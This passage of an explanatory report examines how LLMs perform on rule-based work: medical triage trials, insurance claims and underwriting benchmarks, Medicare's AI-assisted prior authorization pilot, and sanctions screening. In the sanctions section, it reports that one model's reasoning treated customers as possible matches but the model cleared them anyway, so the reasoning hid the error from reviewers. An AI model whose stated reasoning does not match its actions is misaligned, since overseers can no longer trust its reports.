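Clinical officers know which symptoms to ask about and how to record them, while people who consult a chatbot at home usually don't. Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters in the trial that Raman and colleagues later reanalysed. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom worked through medical scenarios involving conditions such as a cold, anaemia and gallstones. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever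 they would normally use, such as a search engine.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the rest on either the diagnosis or the course of action. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

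The models were far better at naming a condition than at deciding whether someone should call an ambulance or see a family doctor, which is usually the more important question for a worried person at home. Even when they were given the whole scenario, with no member of the public involved, they got that decision wrong more than four times in ten. Testing only diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

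The participants were imagining illnesses they didn't have, so the trial measured their decisions, not their health. A person with real gallstones could describe the pain from experience and might try harder to get an answer. The three models are also old, but newer products have had trouble with urgency too. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji describes a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed immediate emergency care. Its advice was more accurate when the scenario included vital signs or laboratory results, which most people at home can't supply.

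## Benchmarks of insurance claims and underwriting

If AI looks most competent where written rules supply the answer, it should look very competent in insurance, because much of the work on a claim is applying the policy's wording to what happened.

An adjuster, or claims handler, decides whether the policy covers a loss and how much the insurer owes. After a kitchen fire, she checks that the policy was in force, works out how the fire started, looks for exclusions and calculates the payment. Once she has the facts, she can decide most of this from the policy text, but she can't use it to check whether the customer's account of the fire is true.

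The wording is also sometimes open to argument. Wilson (2019), an insurance commentator, discusses claims involving boulders and the policy exclusion for "earth movement". Soon after resolving one such claim, he came across a federal and a state case in which courts had applied such exclusions to homeowners' losses. He suggests that customers may do better arguing with a reasonable adjuster than with a judge.

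An underwriter decides whether to insure an applicant and at what price. The answer to the first question is often in the insurer's guidebook. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a market that leases 12,000 square feet and sells groceries in the front half. The guidebook allows less than 5,000 square feet of groceries, so an automated system should reject the application. If neither the application nor outside data shows how much space the groceries take up, the system should refer the case to a person.

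The guidebook is meant to help the insurer collect more in premiums than it pays out in losses. Applicants may leave out facts or present them in a flattering way, as *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) notes, so the underwriter has to estimate those losses from what she can observe.

### Near-perfect scores on simple claims

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025), a working paper from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. It compared LLMs with insurance clerks on standardized exam cases and tested the LLMs on simulated cases from four areas of insurance. It also compared their assessments of real claims with those of a third-party administrator, a company that handles claims for insurers. The LLMs were close to perfect on simple claims and reached up to 94% on complex ones involving several parties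 and policies. They often did better than the humans and reduced claims leakage, the money insurers lose through poor claims handling.

This study is unusual because it uses real claims, and its result is what one would expect if AI is good at applying a contract. But 94% is the best result on complex claims, not the typical one. Agreement between the AI and an administrator also doesn't prove that either was right.

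Models look weaker on other tests. *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) presents 14,430 questions from a Chinese university and lists "decision reasoning" among the main weaknesses of the models it covers.

### Most of the rules right, most of the cases wrong

*InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, divides each claim into true-or-false questions, such as whether an illness began during the policy's waiting period. Its 3,780 cases cover car, property and health insurance and contain 86,656 of these rule judgments, or about 23 per case. Formulas written by claims experts combine the answers into three broader judgments: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it. Those three determine whether the insurer pays,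 and further rules determine how much.

In the published example, a patient claims for a medical bill of 24,000 yuan. The event fell within the waiting period, but an exception for accidents applies. An exclusion also fits the facts, but another exception cancels it, so the insurer must pay. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 yuan of the bill, and other compensation has paid 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 of that and all of the rest, or 7,000 in total. The insurer has already advanced 1,000, so it now owes 6,000. A rule covers every step, but a mistake at any step can change the answer.

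The researchers tested six models. Four claims experts worked through a sample of about 10% of the case families, groups of cases that differ in a few facts. The table compares three of the models with the experts.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Experts (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules judged correctly | 95.5% | 94.6% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| Cases with every rule correct | 36.9% | 32.0% | 14.7% | 92.5% |
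| Correct decision on whether to pay | 80.1% | 79.3% | 80.2% | 96.8% |
| Decision and amount both correct | 69.7% | 73.2% | 64.3% | At least 93% |

The last figure for the experts is a lower bound, calculated from their scores of 96.8% on decisions and 96.3% on amounts. The six models got both the decision and the amount right in 47.5% to 73.2% of cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher than the experts on single rules but about 17 points lower on whether to pay, which matters far more to the customer. Someone who saw only the single-rule scores would call both models expert-level adjusters. The answer to every case follows from written rules, so a lack of judgment in cases the protocol doesn't cover can't explain why the ranking reverses.

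### How small errors add up

A score of 95.48% on single rules overstates how well a model handles whole cases, because a case contains many rules. If a model has a 95.48% chance of getting each of 23 rules right, and its errors are independent, it gets all 23 right about 35% of the time (0.9548²³). GPT-5.6 Sol actually did so 36.9% of the time.

| Accuracy on each rule | Chance of getting all 23 right |
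|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 95.48% | 35% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.7% | 93% |

To get every rule right in about nine cases out of ten, a model would need to be wrong on fewer than one rule in 200. Raising accuracy on individual rules from 95% to 99% would more than double the number of flawless cases, though the improvement looks small on a leaderboard.

Real errors are not fully independent. One property rule covers whether an expense falls under an exclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol got it wrong in 44% of property cases, and those mistakes make up about one in seven of all its rule errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on 87% of single rules. If its errors had been independent, about 4% of its cases would have been flawless. The actual figure was 26.5%, because its errors were concentrated in fewer cases.

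The experts' scores are harder to explain. They applied 94% of the rules correctly and handled 92.5% of cases without a mistake, but if their errors were independent, only about 24% of cases would be flawless. Both figures can be right only if the experts got roughly 80% of the rules wrong in the remaining 7.5% of cases. An expert who misunderstood a whole claim might do that, but it would be strange, and the researchers don't discuss it. The payout figures are a safer basis for comparison.

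Requiring an adjuster to apply every rule correctly is also too strict a test. In 48% of all cases, GPT-5.6 Sol got at least one rule wrong but still reached the right decision. Some rules don't affect the decision, for example when the claim would fail for another reason anyway. The models are worse at settling claims than their rule-by-rule scores suggest, but better than their all-or-nothing scores suggest.

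### How fair the comparison with experts is

For single rules, each model received the claim file and the text of the rule. Later, separate requests for the broader judgments and the payout included the claim file but neither the rule texts nor the model's earlier answers. The experts, by contrast, had the rules and the calculation instructions throughout.

This probably accounts for part of the 17-point gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's decision on whether to pay was right 86% of the time when it had judged every rule in the case correctly, and 76% of the time when it had made at least one rule error. The difference would probably have been larger if the decisions had rested on the rule judgments. An insurer could give the model the rules, have it judge them one at a time, and let ordinary software apply the experts' formulas to those judgments. That would have corrected the 5% of cases in which GPT-5.6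 Sol got every rule right but the decision wrong. The researchers don't report how the remaining cases would have come out.

The models scored lowest, at 70% to 76%, on what happened and why, which was the experts' best category, at 97.6%. This could mean models are poor at working out causes from evidence, where an adjuster's judgment would matter most. But in the published example, this category also includes whether the waiting period applies, and a model without the rule texts might not address that under this category. When GPT-5.6 Sol got this category wrong, it still made the right payout decision 58% of the time.

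GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the cases, which might have given it an advantage. To check, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write a second set. Payout accuracy changed by no more than 1.1 points for any model on any type of insurance, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no consistent advantage on its own cases.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Three of the six were "Flash" models, which companies design for speed and low cost, and a fourth, Qwen3.5-27B, was also small. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Claude models. Because small gains per rule add up quickly, a better model could close much of the gap.

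### One changed fact in a claim

*InsClaimBench* also contains 3,405 counterfactual pairs, like those in MedEinst. In each pair, the answer to one chosen rule reverses.

When the right answer to a rule changed, GPT-5.6 Sol answered both versions of the case correctly 84% of the time, compared with 68% for the three broader judgments. When it had judged the original case correctly and the broader judgment should have changed, it repeated its old answer 30% of the time. The other models did so 29% to 40% of the time.

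Even when a model judged every changed rule correctly in both versions and calculated the original payment correctly, it got the new payment wrong in 9% to 19% of pairs.

A model can also get the payment right despite misjudging the claim. In an invented example, a claim is outside the insured period and falls under an exclusion, so the insurer owes nothing. If a new fact removes the exclusion, the insurer still owes nothing, and a model that misses the new fact still gets the amount right. The researchers looked at pairs in which the payment should have stayed the same and the model got it right both times, but at least one broader judgment should have changed. The models got such a judgment wrong in 27% to 68% of these pairs. Checking only the payments would miss these errors, and the same model might pay the wrong amount on the next claim.

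### A company's own rules

The tests described so far give the model a complete file. Underwriters often have to ask for the information they need, and their employer's rules may differ from the industry's. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), from the technology company Snorkel AI, introduces UNDERWRITE, a benchmark that includes both conditions. In its 300 tasks, an AI assistant helps an underwriter at a fictional insurer with decisions such as whether to consider an applicant or which policy limits to offer. Another model plays the underwriter and reveals no more than two facts at a time. Professional underwriters reviewed the tasks and the fictional insurer's rules.

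In one of the harder tasks, the assistant has to find out whether an applicant counts as a small business. It looks up the applicant's industry code in a 2022 classification, converts it to the 2012 version, and checks whether the government's size limit for that industry is based on revenue or the number of employees. It then has to ask the underwriter for the applicant's revenue or number of employees, whichever the limit uses.

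Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 13 models, with about 90% of its answers correct. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 83%, and two models scored 30%. No human underwriters took the test, so the results can't show how the models compare with people.

Dsouza and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how surprising each correct answer was, without showing them the company's rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got nearly 100% of the least surprising tasks right but only 66% of the most surprising ones. An exam on standard industry practice would have made it look almost perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell only from 92% to 88%, so stronger models may largely overcome the difficulty with surprising answers. The surprising tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

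In 58% to 66% of the tasks that called for product recommendations, the smallest OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, recommended types of insurance that the company didn't sell. Other insurers commonly sell these products, so the models had probably learned about them in training. Models make the same kind of mistake when they give the familiar answer to an altered exam question.

Consistency also matters in underwriting, since two identical applicants should get the same decision. Dsouza and colleagues ran the tasks up to four times with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted a task as correct only if every attempt was. The models' scores fell by roughly 20%. If GPT-5's errors had been purely random, its score would have fallen from 83% to about 48% over four attempts. It must therefore have failed some tasks repeatedly, and an insurer could learn to send those to a person.

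### Guessing that the patient qualifies

In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether models recognize when a case can't yet be decided under South Korea's national rules on paying for cancer drugs. They wrote three cases for each of 74 treatments for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. In one the patient qualifies, in another she doesn't, and in the third a required fact is missing, so the reviewer can't tell.

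For example, the insurer pays for the drug topotecan in cervical cancer if the cancer has returned and this is the patient's second line of treatment. A patient with recurrent cancer who is on her first line doesn't qualify. If the file omits the line of treatment, the correct answer is "undeterminable". The researchers gave six models the official guideline and explained all three answers in the prompt.

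| | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who qualify | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Patients who don't qualify | 86.5% | 97.3% |
| Cases with a missing fact | 44.6% | 70.3% |

When a fact was missing, the models usually assumed that the patient qualified. GPT-5.4 did so in half of these cases. Of the 235 errors that all the models made, 196 came from this assumption. These errors can cost the hospital money, because Korea's insurer reviews claims after treatment and can refuse to pay. One cycle of these drugs typically costs about $2,200 to $4,400.

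GPT-5.4 scored 78% with incomplete files included, but would have scored roughly 95% on a benchmark with only complete files. The prompt defined what to do when a file was incomplete, so a lack of written rules doesn't explain its mistakes on those files. GPT-5.4 was good at checking the facts it had against the guideline, but much worse at noticing which facts it still needed.

Some of these guesses would be reasonable in a clinic. If a patient's record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may sensibly assume there was none, but an insurance reviewer has to treat the omission as missing evidence. Seo and colleagues accept that their results apply only to this stricter reasoning. Some conditions were also easy to overlook. Most models consistently missed one that limits certain drugs to approved hospitals and appears only in a footnote.

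Clinical experts pointed out that the insurer pays for some treatments that don't strictly meet the guideline, but the researchers still based the answer key on the guideline. An experienced reviewer who knew what the insurer pays for could therefore score lower than a model that knew only the document. No human reviewers took the test for comparison, so nobody knows whether this would have changed the ranking.

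Telling the models to check each condition step by step didn't significantly improve their scores. Richardson and colleagues had more success splitting the task into stages. Their system first checks whether an application is clear, then looks for missing facts in outside data, and refers the case to a person if it can't find them. On 635 invented applications, it did better than a single model, with the largest gains where information was missing or the answer took several steps. The same team designed the system and the test, so an insurer should try it on other applications before relying on it.

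### Fraud, disputed wording and eventual losses

None of these benchmarks shows whether a model would notice a staged accident or a padded repair bill. *InsClaimBench* includes rules about honest disclosure, but each file contains the evidence needed to apply them. *InsClaimBench* acknowledges that real files may have missing or conflicting evidence. The benchmarks also leave out phone calls, where a story that changes from one call to the next might make an experienced adjuster suspicious of a customer.

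The benchmarks don't cover disputed wording well either, since each rule in a claim file has one correct answer. Manathunga and Doan (2026, *Variance*) come closer by testing whether LLMs can predict how disputed workers' compensation cases end. Most states send such disputes to administrative boards, which can be wrong, just as expert panels can. Appeals can provide better evidence about refusals, including those in Medicare's AI-assisted prior authorization pilot, although many people never appeal.

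An underwriter has done well if the premiums from the businesses she accepts exceed their eventual losses, which may take years to become clear. None of the underwriting tests measures this. If a guidebook's rules exclude a 6,000-square-foot grocery shop that would never have made a claim, an underwriter who accepts it anyway would lose points on the test while earning her employer money. But she might also be wrong about most of her exceptions, as professionals often are when they override a formula.

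Insurers' records of which customers later made claims could help settle the question, though insurers don't know whether the applicants they turned away would have made claims. An insurer could find out by accepting a random sample of the applicants its guidebook rejects, but it would have to pay their claims.

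## Medicare's AI-assisted prior authorization pilot

The insurance benchmarks mostly used invented claims, so a model's mistakes didn't keep anyone from getting treatment. Since January 2026, private firms have used AI to review real Medicare prior authorization requests against written rules about what the program covers.

Medicare's pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), requires prior authorization for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. This means that a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient has it. Private insurers routinely require this, but traditional Medicare rarely did. About 207,500 people in those states received at least one of these services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. Most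 of them were being treated for pain.

Bill Curry, who raises cattle in rural Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that on one trip in February he learned he needed approval first, so he went home and returned about a month later for the injection. A tally of decisions would presumably count his case as an approval, despite the delay and his ten hours of driving.

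### How a firm decides a request

The doctor sends the patient's records to the firm responsible for her state, which should normally decide within three days. The AI may not refuse a request by itself. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with another physician. She can also skip prior authorization, treat the patient and have the firm review the claim before Medicare pays.

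CMS says that the pilot leaves the coverage rules unchanged and only checks earlier whether they are met. In a hypothetical case, a rule requires six weeks of physical therapy before a spinal injection, but the patient can't do the exercises because of a broken ankle. A reviewer who refuses the injection has applied the rule correctly, though a good doctor might still recommend the injection. The refusal would also pass CMS's audit, which is a process measure of whether the firms' decisions match the coverage rules.

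But the rules often protect patients. One service in the pilot is keyhole knee surgery (arthroscopy) for osteoarthritis, and CMS points out that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. Another is skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. KFF found that Medicare's spending on these rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mostly because of higher prices. Government investigators also reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. A firm that reliably refused such claims would be useful even if it showed no judgment.

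### What the firms earn from a refusal

The firms receive a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a requested treatment. The contractors that ordinarily review Medicare claims before payment are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

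CMS has tried to limit firms' incentive to refuse too many requests. A firm loses its payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds, bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions and can lose its place in the pilot if it makes too many errors. A poor quality score also lowers its payments, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first large batch of those records, which EFF released in September.

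An invented example shows roughly how strong that penalty is. Suppose a firm earns $100 for every refusal that stands, and 800 of the requests it receives deserve refusal. If it refuses only those, it earns $80,000. If it also wrongly refuses 200 others, and appeals reverse ten of them, it is paid for 990 refusals, or $99,000. A 10% penalty reduces this to $89,100, which is still more than the $80,000 it would have earned without mistakes. With only 60 wrong refusals, three of them reversed, the same penalty would leave it with about $77,100, so the mistakes would cost it money. The real incentive to refuse wrongly is weaker, because some doctors would resubmit and win approval without an appeal.

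### Refusals in the first months

Two of the firms together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to the records EFF obtained. One of them, Virtix Health, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

That figure doesn't establish that Virtix was wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected that doctors overuse them, so an accurate reviewer would refuse a fair number of requests. One patient may also account for several refusals if the doctor kept resubmitting. Some refusals may have been for missing documents, and those patients may have qualified for the treatment.

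PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests in Texas are approved on first submission, rising to 84% after review by physicians at Cohere Health, the firm handling that state. About 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first are therefore approved later. The AI may have misjudged those 22, or it may have passed uncertain cases to a physician, as it should. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what documents to send, which suggests that paperwork explains some of the initial failures.

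Private Medicare Advantage plans, which the government pays to cover people who opt out of traditional Medicare, fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. But they require approval for a much wider range of services, so the comparison with Texas is weak evidence about accuracy.

A high approval rate can be just as misleading. About a month before launch, Innovaccer, the firm for Ohio, told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was finished. Judged by its approval rate or its reversals on appeal, the firm would have looked excellent without reviewing any requests.

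Approval rates will also change as CMS exempts doctors with good records. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* page lists the threshold as an average approval rate of 80%, although PYMNTS had reported a planned threshold of 90%. If half the requests in a state come from doctors who win approval 90% of the time and half from doctors who win it 50% of the time, the overall rate is 70%. Once the first group is exempt, the rate drops to 50%, even if the AI and the reviewers decide the remaining requests as before.

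### Letters from Medicare officials

Some doctors waited far longer than three days for an answer, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six firms about such problems. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the letters, which became public in October.

| Firm and state | What CMS complained about | The firm's response |
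|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients by late February | Said the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply among the released records |
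| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | No written reply among the released records |

CMS questioned the decisions themselves only in its letter to Virtix. It wanted to know whether the firm was following the program's guidance, but a suspicious pattern of decisions could come from the AI, the clinicians who reviewed its refusals, or the firm's interpretation of the rules. EFF says CMS also required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its problems, while Hanson describes such a demand only for Innovaccer. Virtix told OPB that procedural problems in the first months were a natural part of a pilot (*Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, 2026).

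The delays had mundane causes. Senator Cantwell's office's *WISeR Snapshot Report* says that only the employee who submitted a request could follow it in Virtix's system, so nobody else at the hospital could check on it when she was away. In Arizona, Zyter approved some treatments, but Medicare refused to pay for them because the claims lacked a tracking number. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says that another contractor has to generate this number, which can take 24 to 36 hours.

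Such delays can do harm even when the final decision is right. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that the hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. An Ohio provider described patients calling in tears over delayed pain treatment. These accounts come from people with reason to dislike the new paperwork, and Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether any patient lost necessary care. But a test of an AI's accuracy on complete files would miss these problems.

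### Reversals on appeal

When someone wins an appeal against a refusal, a second decision-maker has reviewed the case and disagreed with the first. The share of refusals reversed on appeal is therefore an outcome measure, and it is harder for a firm to influence than its own account of its accuracy. There seems to be no public reversal rate for WISeR yet. In June, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS asking for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

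Even a published reversal rate would leave a lot unknown, because it covers only the denials that people appeal. Suppose, as an invented example, that people appeal 7% of denials and two-thirds of those appeals succeed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to 70 appeals and about 47 reversals. If every appeal reached the right answer, we would know that 47 denials were wrong and 23 were right, but nothing about the other 930. The error rate could be anywhere from 4.7%, if all 930 were right, to 97.7%, if all were wrong.

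It would probably be well below two-thirds, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases don't appeal, because they are too ill, don't know they can or have nobody to help with the forms.

WISeR's design makes this worse. Only a denied claim can be appealed, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. A doctor who goes ahead after a refusal must first warn the patient that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill will go without treatment and have no claim to appeal, so the measure misses the people whom a wrong refusal hurts most. It also misses wrong approvals, since nobody appeals those.

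A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. If the original file omitted a required scan and the doctor supplies it on appeal, both decisions may have been correct. And an appeal decided under the same coverage rules tests whether the firm applied those rules properly, which may not show what care was best for the patient.

High reversal rates also occur outside this pilot. In a 2026 report listed by POZ, a health magazine, the US health department's inspector general found that when people appealed a denied admission to a skilled nursing facility, Medicare Advantage insurers nearly always reversed their own decisions. These facilities provide nursing and rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. The inspector general said the result raised concerns about the initial denials.

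The inspector general's report wasn't specifically about AI, so a similar rate in WISeR would not by itself show that the AI was at fault. KFF notes that several large insurers have faced lawsuits and congressional investigations over algorithms that sharply increased denials of care after a hospital stay. Some of the denials in the inspector general's report may have involved such software, so the report can't serve as a baseline for human reviewers alone.

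### Separating the AI from the people and the payments

Neither CMS nor the firms have published how accurate the AI is, and EFF says little is known about how it works. A refusal in WISeR depends on the AI's recommendation, a clinician's review of it, the documents the doctor sent, and a firm that earns money when the refusal stands. If Virtix refused too many requests, the AI could be the whole cause or hardly any of it. A good record wouldn't prove that the AI was accurate either, because the clinicians might have caught its mistakes.

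How well clinicians do this is important but unknown. In the Nigerian study, health workers were only slightly better than chance at identifying the LLM's useful recommendations. WISeR's reviewers have more specific rules to check against, which should help, but they work for or with a firm that benefits when they agree to a refusal. The insurance benchmarks can't tell us how well the reviewers will do, because nobody has shown that the firms use similar models, and the models that handled incomplete Korean cancer claims badly tended to approve too many.

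CMS could learn more by having each firm record the AI's recommendation before a clinician sees it. Independent clinicians could then judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without knowing the decisions. If ordinary Medicare reviewers, paid only for their costs, decided the same requests, CMS could compare how well the AI and human experts apply the rules. Researchers would also have to follow patients to find out whether they are better off, for instance by asking about pain six months later in the pilot states and in similar states without the pilot.

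Savings are an even less reliable guide. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on the pilot's services in 2024, and in January 2026 CMS also cut what it pays for them nationwide. CMS expects the cut alone to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%. A large fall in spending in the six pilot states would therefore be evidence that the AI had found waste only if spending fell clearly more there than elsewhere.

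### Status and possible expansion

The pilot is due to run through 2031, but Congress could end it sooner. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. In June a House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the bill containing the ban stalled. WISeR was still running in November under a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11. Democrats, who have led the opposition to the pilot, take control of both chambers on January 3.

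If the pilot continues, CMS may add more firms, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document lists possible additions, including cancer treatment, air ambulances and drugs that have no public coverage criteria. CMS currently limits the pilot to services with such criteria, so if it added those drugs, the firms would have to decide requests without a public rule to check them against.

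## Compliance work and agents scored on following policy

It is harder to find out whether an AI, or anyone else, is good at the job in compliance than in medicine or insurance, because when a bank wrongly clears a criminal's payment, often only the criminal knows. A patient who is wrongly refused treatment in Medicare's pilot at least knows about the refusal.

Banks must watch for money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime to look legitimate. Suppose a student's account that usually holds a few hundred dollars receives $40,000 in a week and sends it abroad. The bank's software raises an alert. A level-1 analyst either clears it or passes it to an investigator, who might learn that the student's parents were paying her tuition. If the investigator finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, normally within 30 days. Hundreds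 of law enforcement and regulatory agencies can then search for the report.

An examiner can easily check whether the analyst gave a reason and whether the SAR arrived on time. The legal requirements also concern things a bank can document. FinCEN's April proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), lists the traditional "four pillars" of a program as internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. Neither the examiner nor the bank can usually tell how many of the cleared customers were criminals. An unsure analyst therefore has good reason to pass the alert on, because a needless SAR rarely gets anyone into trouble.

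### How many reports lead to a case

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are required for cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they seem suspicious.

The best figures on what happens after banks file reports come from the criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In almost 89% of their investigations, there was some kind of bank report on the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one (IRS, 2026). Anthony (2026) estimates that this amounts to about 275 investigations a year in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. His figure appears to cover only investigations that began with a suspicious activity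 report (SAR), and the total for all bank reports would be about 308. If his estimate is right, one IRS investigation began for roughly every 17,500 SARs.

That ratio understates how useful SARs are, because the IRS is only one of the agencies that use them. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to bank reports in the same year, although FinCEN doesn't say how many cases the reports started. A SAR can also help years later, when a detective searches for a name. So it is hard to mark any single SAR as right or wrong, whether a person or an AI decided to file it.

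Banks learn little about which of their reports helped law enforcement. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes a GAO finding that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on how the reports affect cases, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback.

The changes that US regulators proposed this year may not help much. The regulators want examiners to look at effectiveness instead of technical compliance, but Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) explains that FinCEN would call a program effective if the bank establishes and maintains it. The law firm Orrick, in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), finds it unclear whether banks would run their programs very differently. In 2020 FinCEN had asked for comments on a definition closer to an outcome measure, which also required a program to give the authorities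 highly useful information.

### Sanctions alerts with a known answer

Banks also have to check whether customers are on sanctions lists. Nearly all the alerts from these checks are false, because many people have similar names. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested whether LLMs that a bank can run on its own computers could do the level-1 analyst's job of reviewing these alerts. He invented 12,200 customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the British and EU lists, so he knew the right answer for each one.

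The models followed a written policy that let them clear an alert only if the customer's birth date clearly conflicted with every date on the list entry, or if the name was a different one rather than another spelling of the same name. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted.

| | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers passed to level 2, per 1,000 screened |
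|---|---|---|
| Simple date rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The first column leaves out 21 customers whose birth dates Huyut's software generated wrongly. The models seemed about as safe as the rule when these customers were included.

The LLMs were more useful for the part of this job that needs judgment than for the codified part. They assessed the dates correctly in about 98% of alerts, which isn't good enough when a simple comparison gets every one right. But they did much better than the rule at recognising that two similar surnames belonged to different people. No human analysts took the test, so it can't show how the models compare with experts.

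The rule's perfect score also comes from the design of the test. Apart from the 21 mistakes, every listed customer had a birth date that the policy treats as compatible with the list. A real sanctioned person might use a false passport with a different birth date, but the test had no such customers. The rule would clear him immediately, whereas an experienced analyst might notice something odd.

Qwen's mistakes would be particularly hard for an examiner to find. In 17 of its 24 misses, its reasoning correctly treated the name and date as a possible match, but it cleared the customer anyway. Someone who read only the reasoning would find nothing wrong. Huyut recommends that people review the alerts a model clears, since those are where a listed person could be missed.

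LLMs compare better with conventional name-matching software. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) found that LLMs reduced false alerts by 92% and increased detection by 11% relative to the best such software. Improving the search could matter more than improving the analyst's work, because nobody reviews a customer who never triggers an alert. In Huyut's test, conventional matching missed 31% of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings.

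### Answer keys taken from past decisions

Researchers seldom know the truth about real customers, so they often have to rely on a compliance team's decisions. In *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a system called ARIA on 11,846 real name-screening cases from TikTok Pay, a payment service. Only 156 were matches. After asking human experts up to 1,000 questions, ARIA found 89% of the matches and correctly cleared 80% of the other cases, which would leave about 2,300 false matches.

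The human experts scored 100% on both measures, almost certainly because their own decisions were the answer key, though He and colleagues don't state this. If so, the score shows only that the experts agreed with themselves. The test would also have marked ARIA wrong for flagging a genuine match that an expert had cleared.

An answer key made from analysts' decisions also rewards a model for copying their caution. Suppose analysts review 1,000 alerts, of which 15 involve a crime. To be safe, they report 100 customers, including ten of the 15 criminals. A model that copies them exactly scores 100%, although it makes 90 needless reports and misses five criminals. A better model reports 40 customers, including 14 of the criminals. If 36 of its reports match the analysts', it appears to have missed 64 of the 100 customers it should have reported.

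### Tests that start from real crimes

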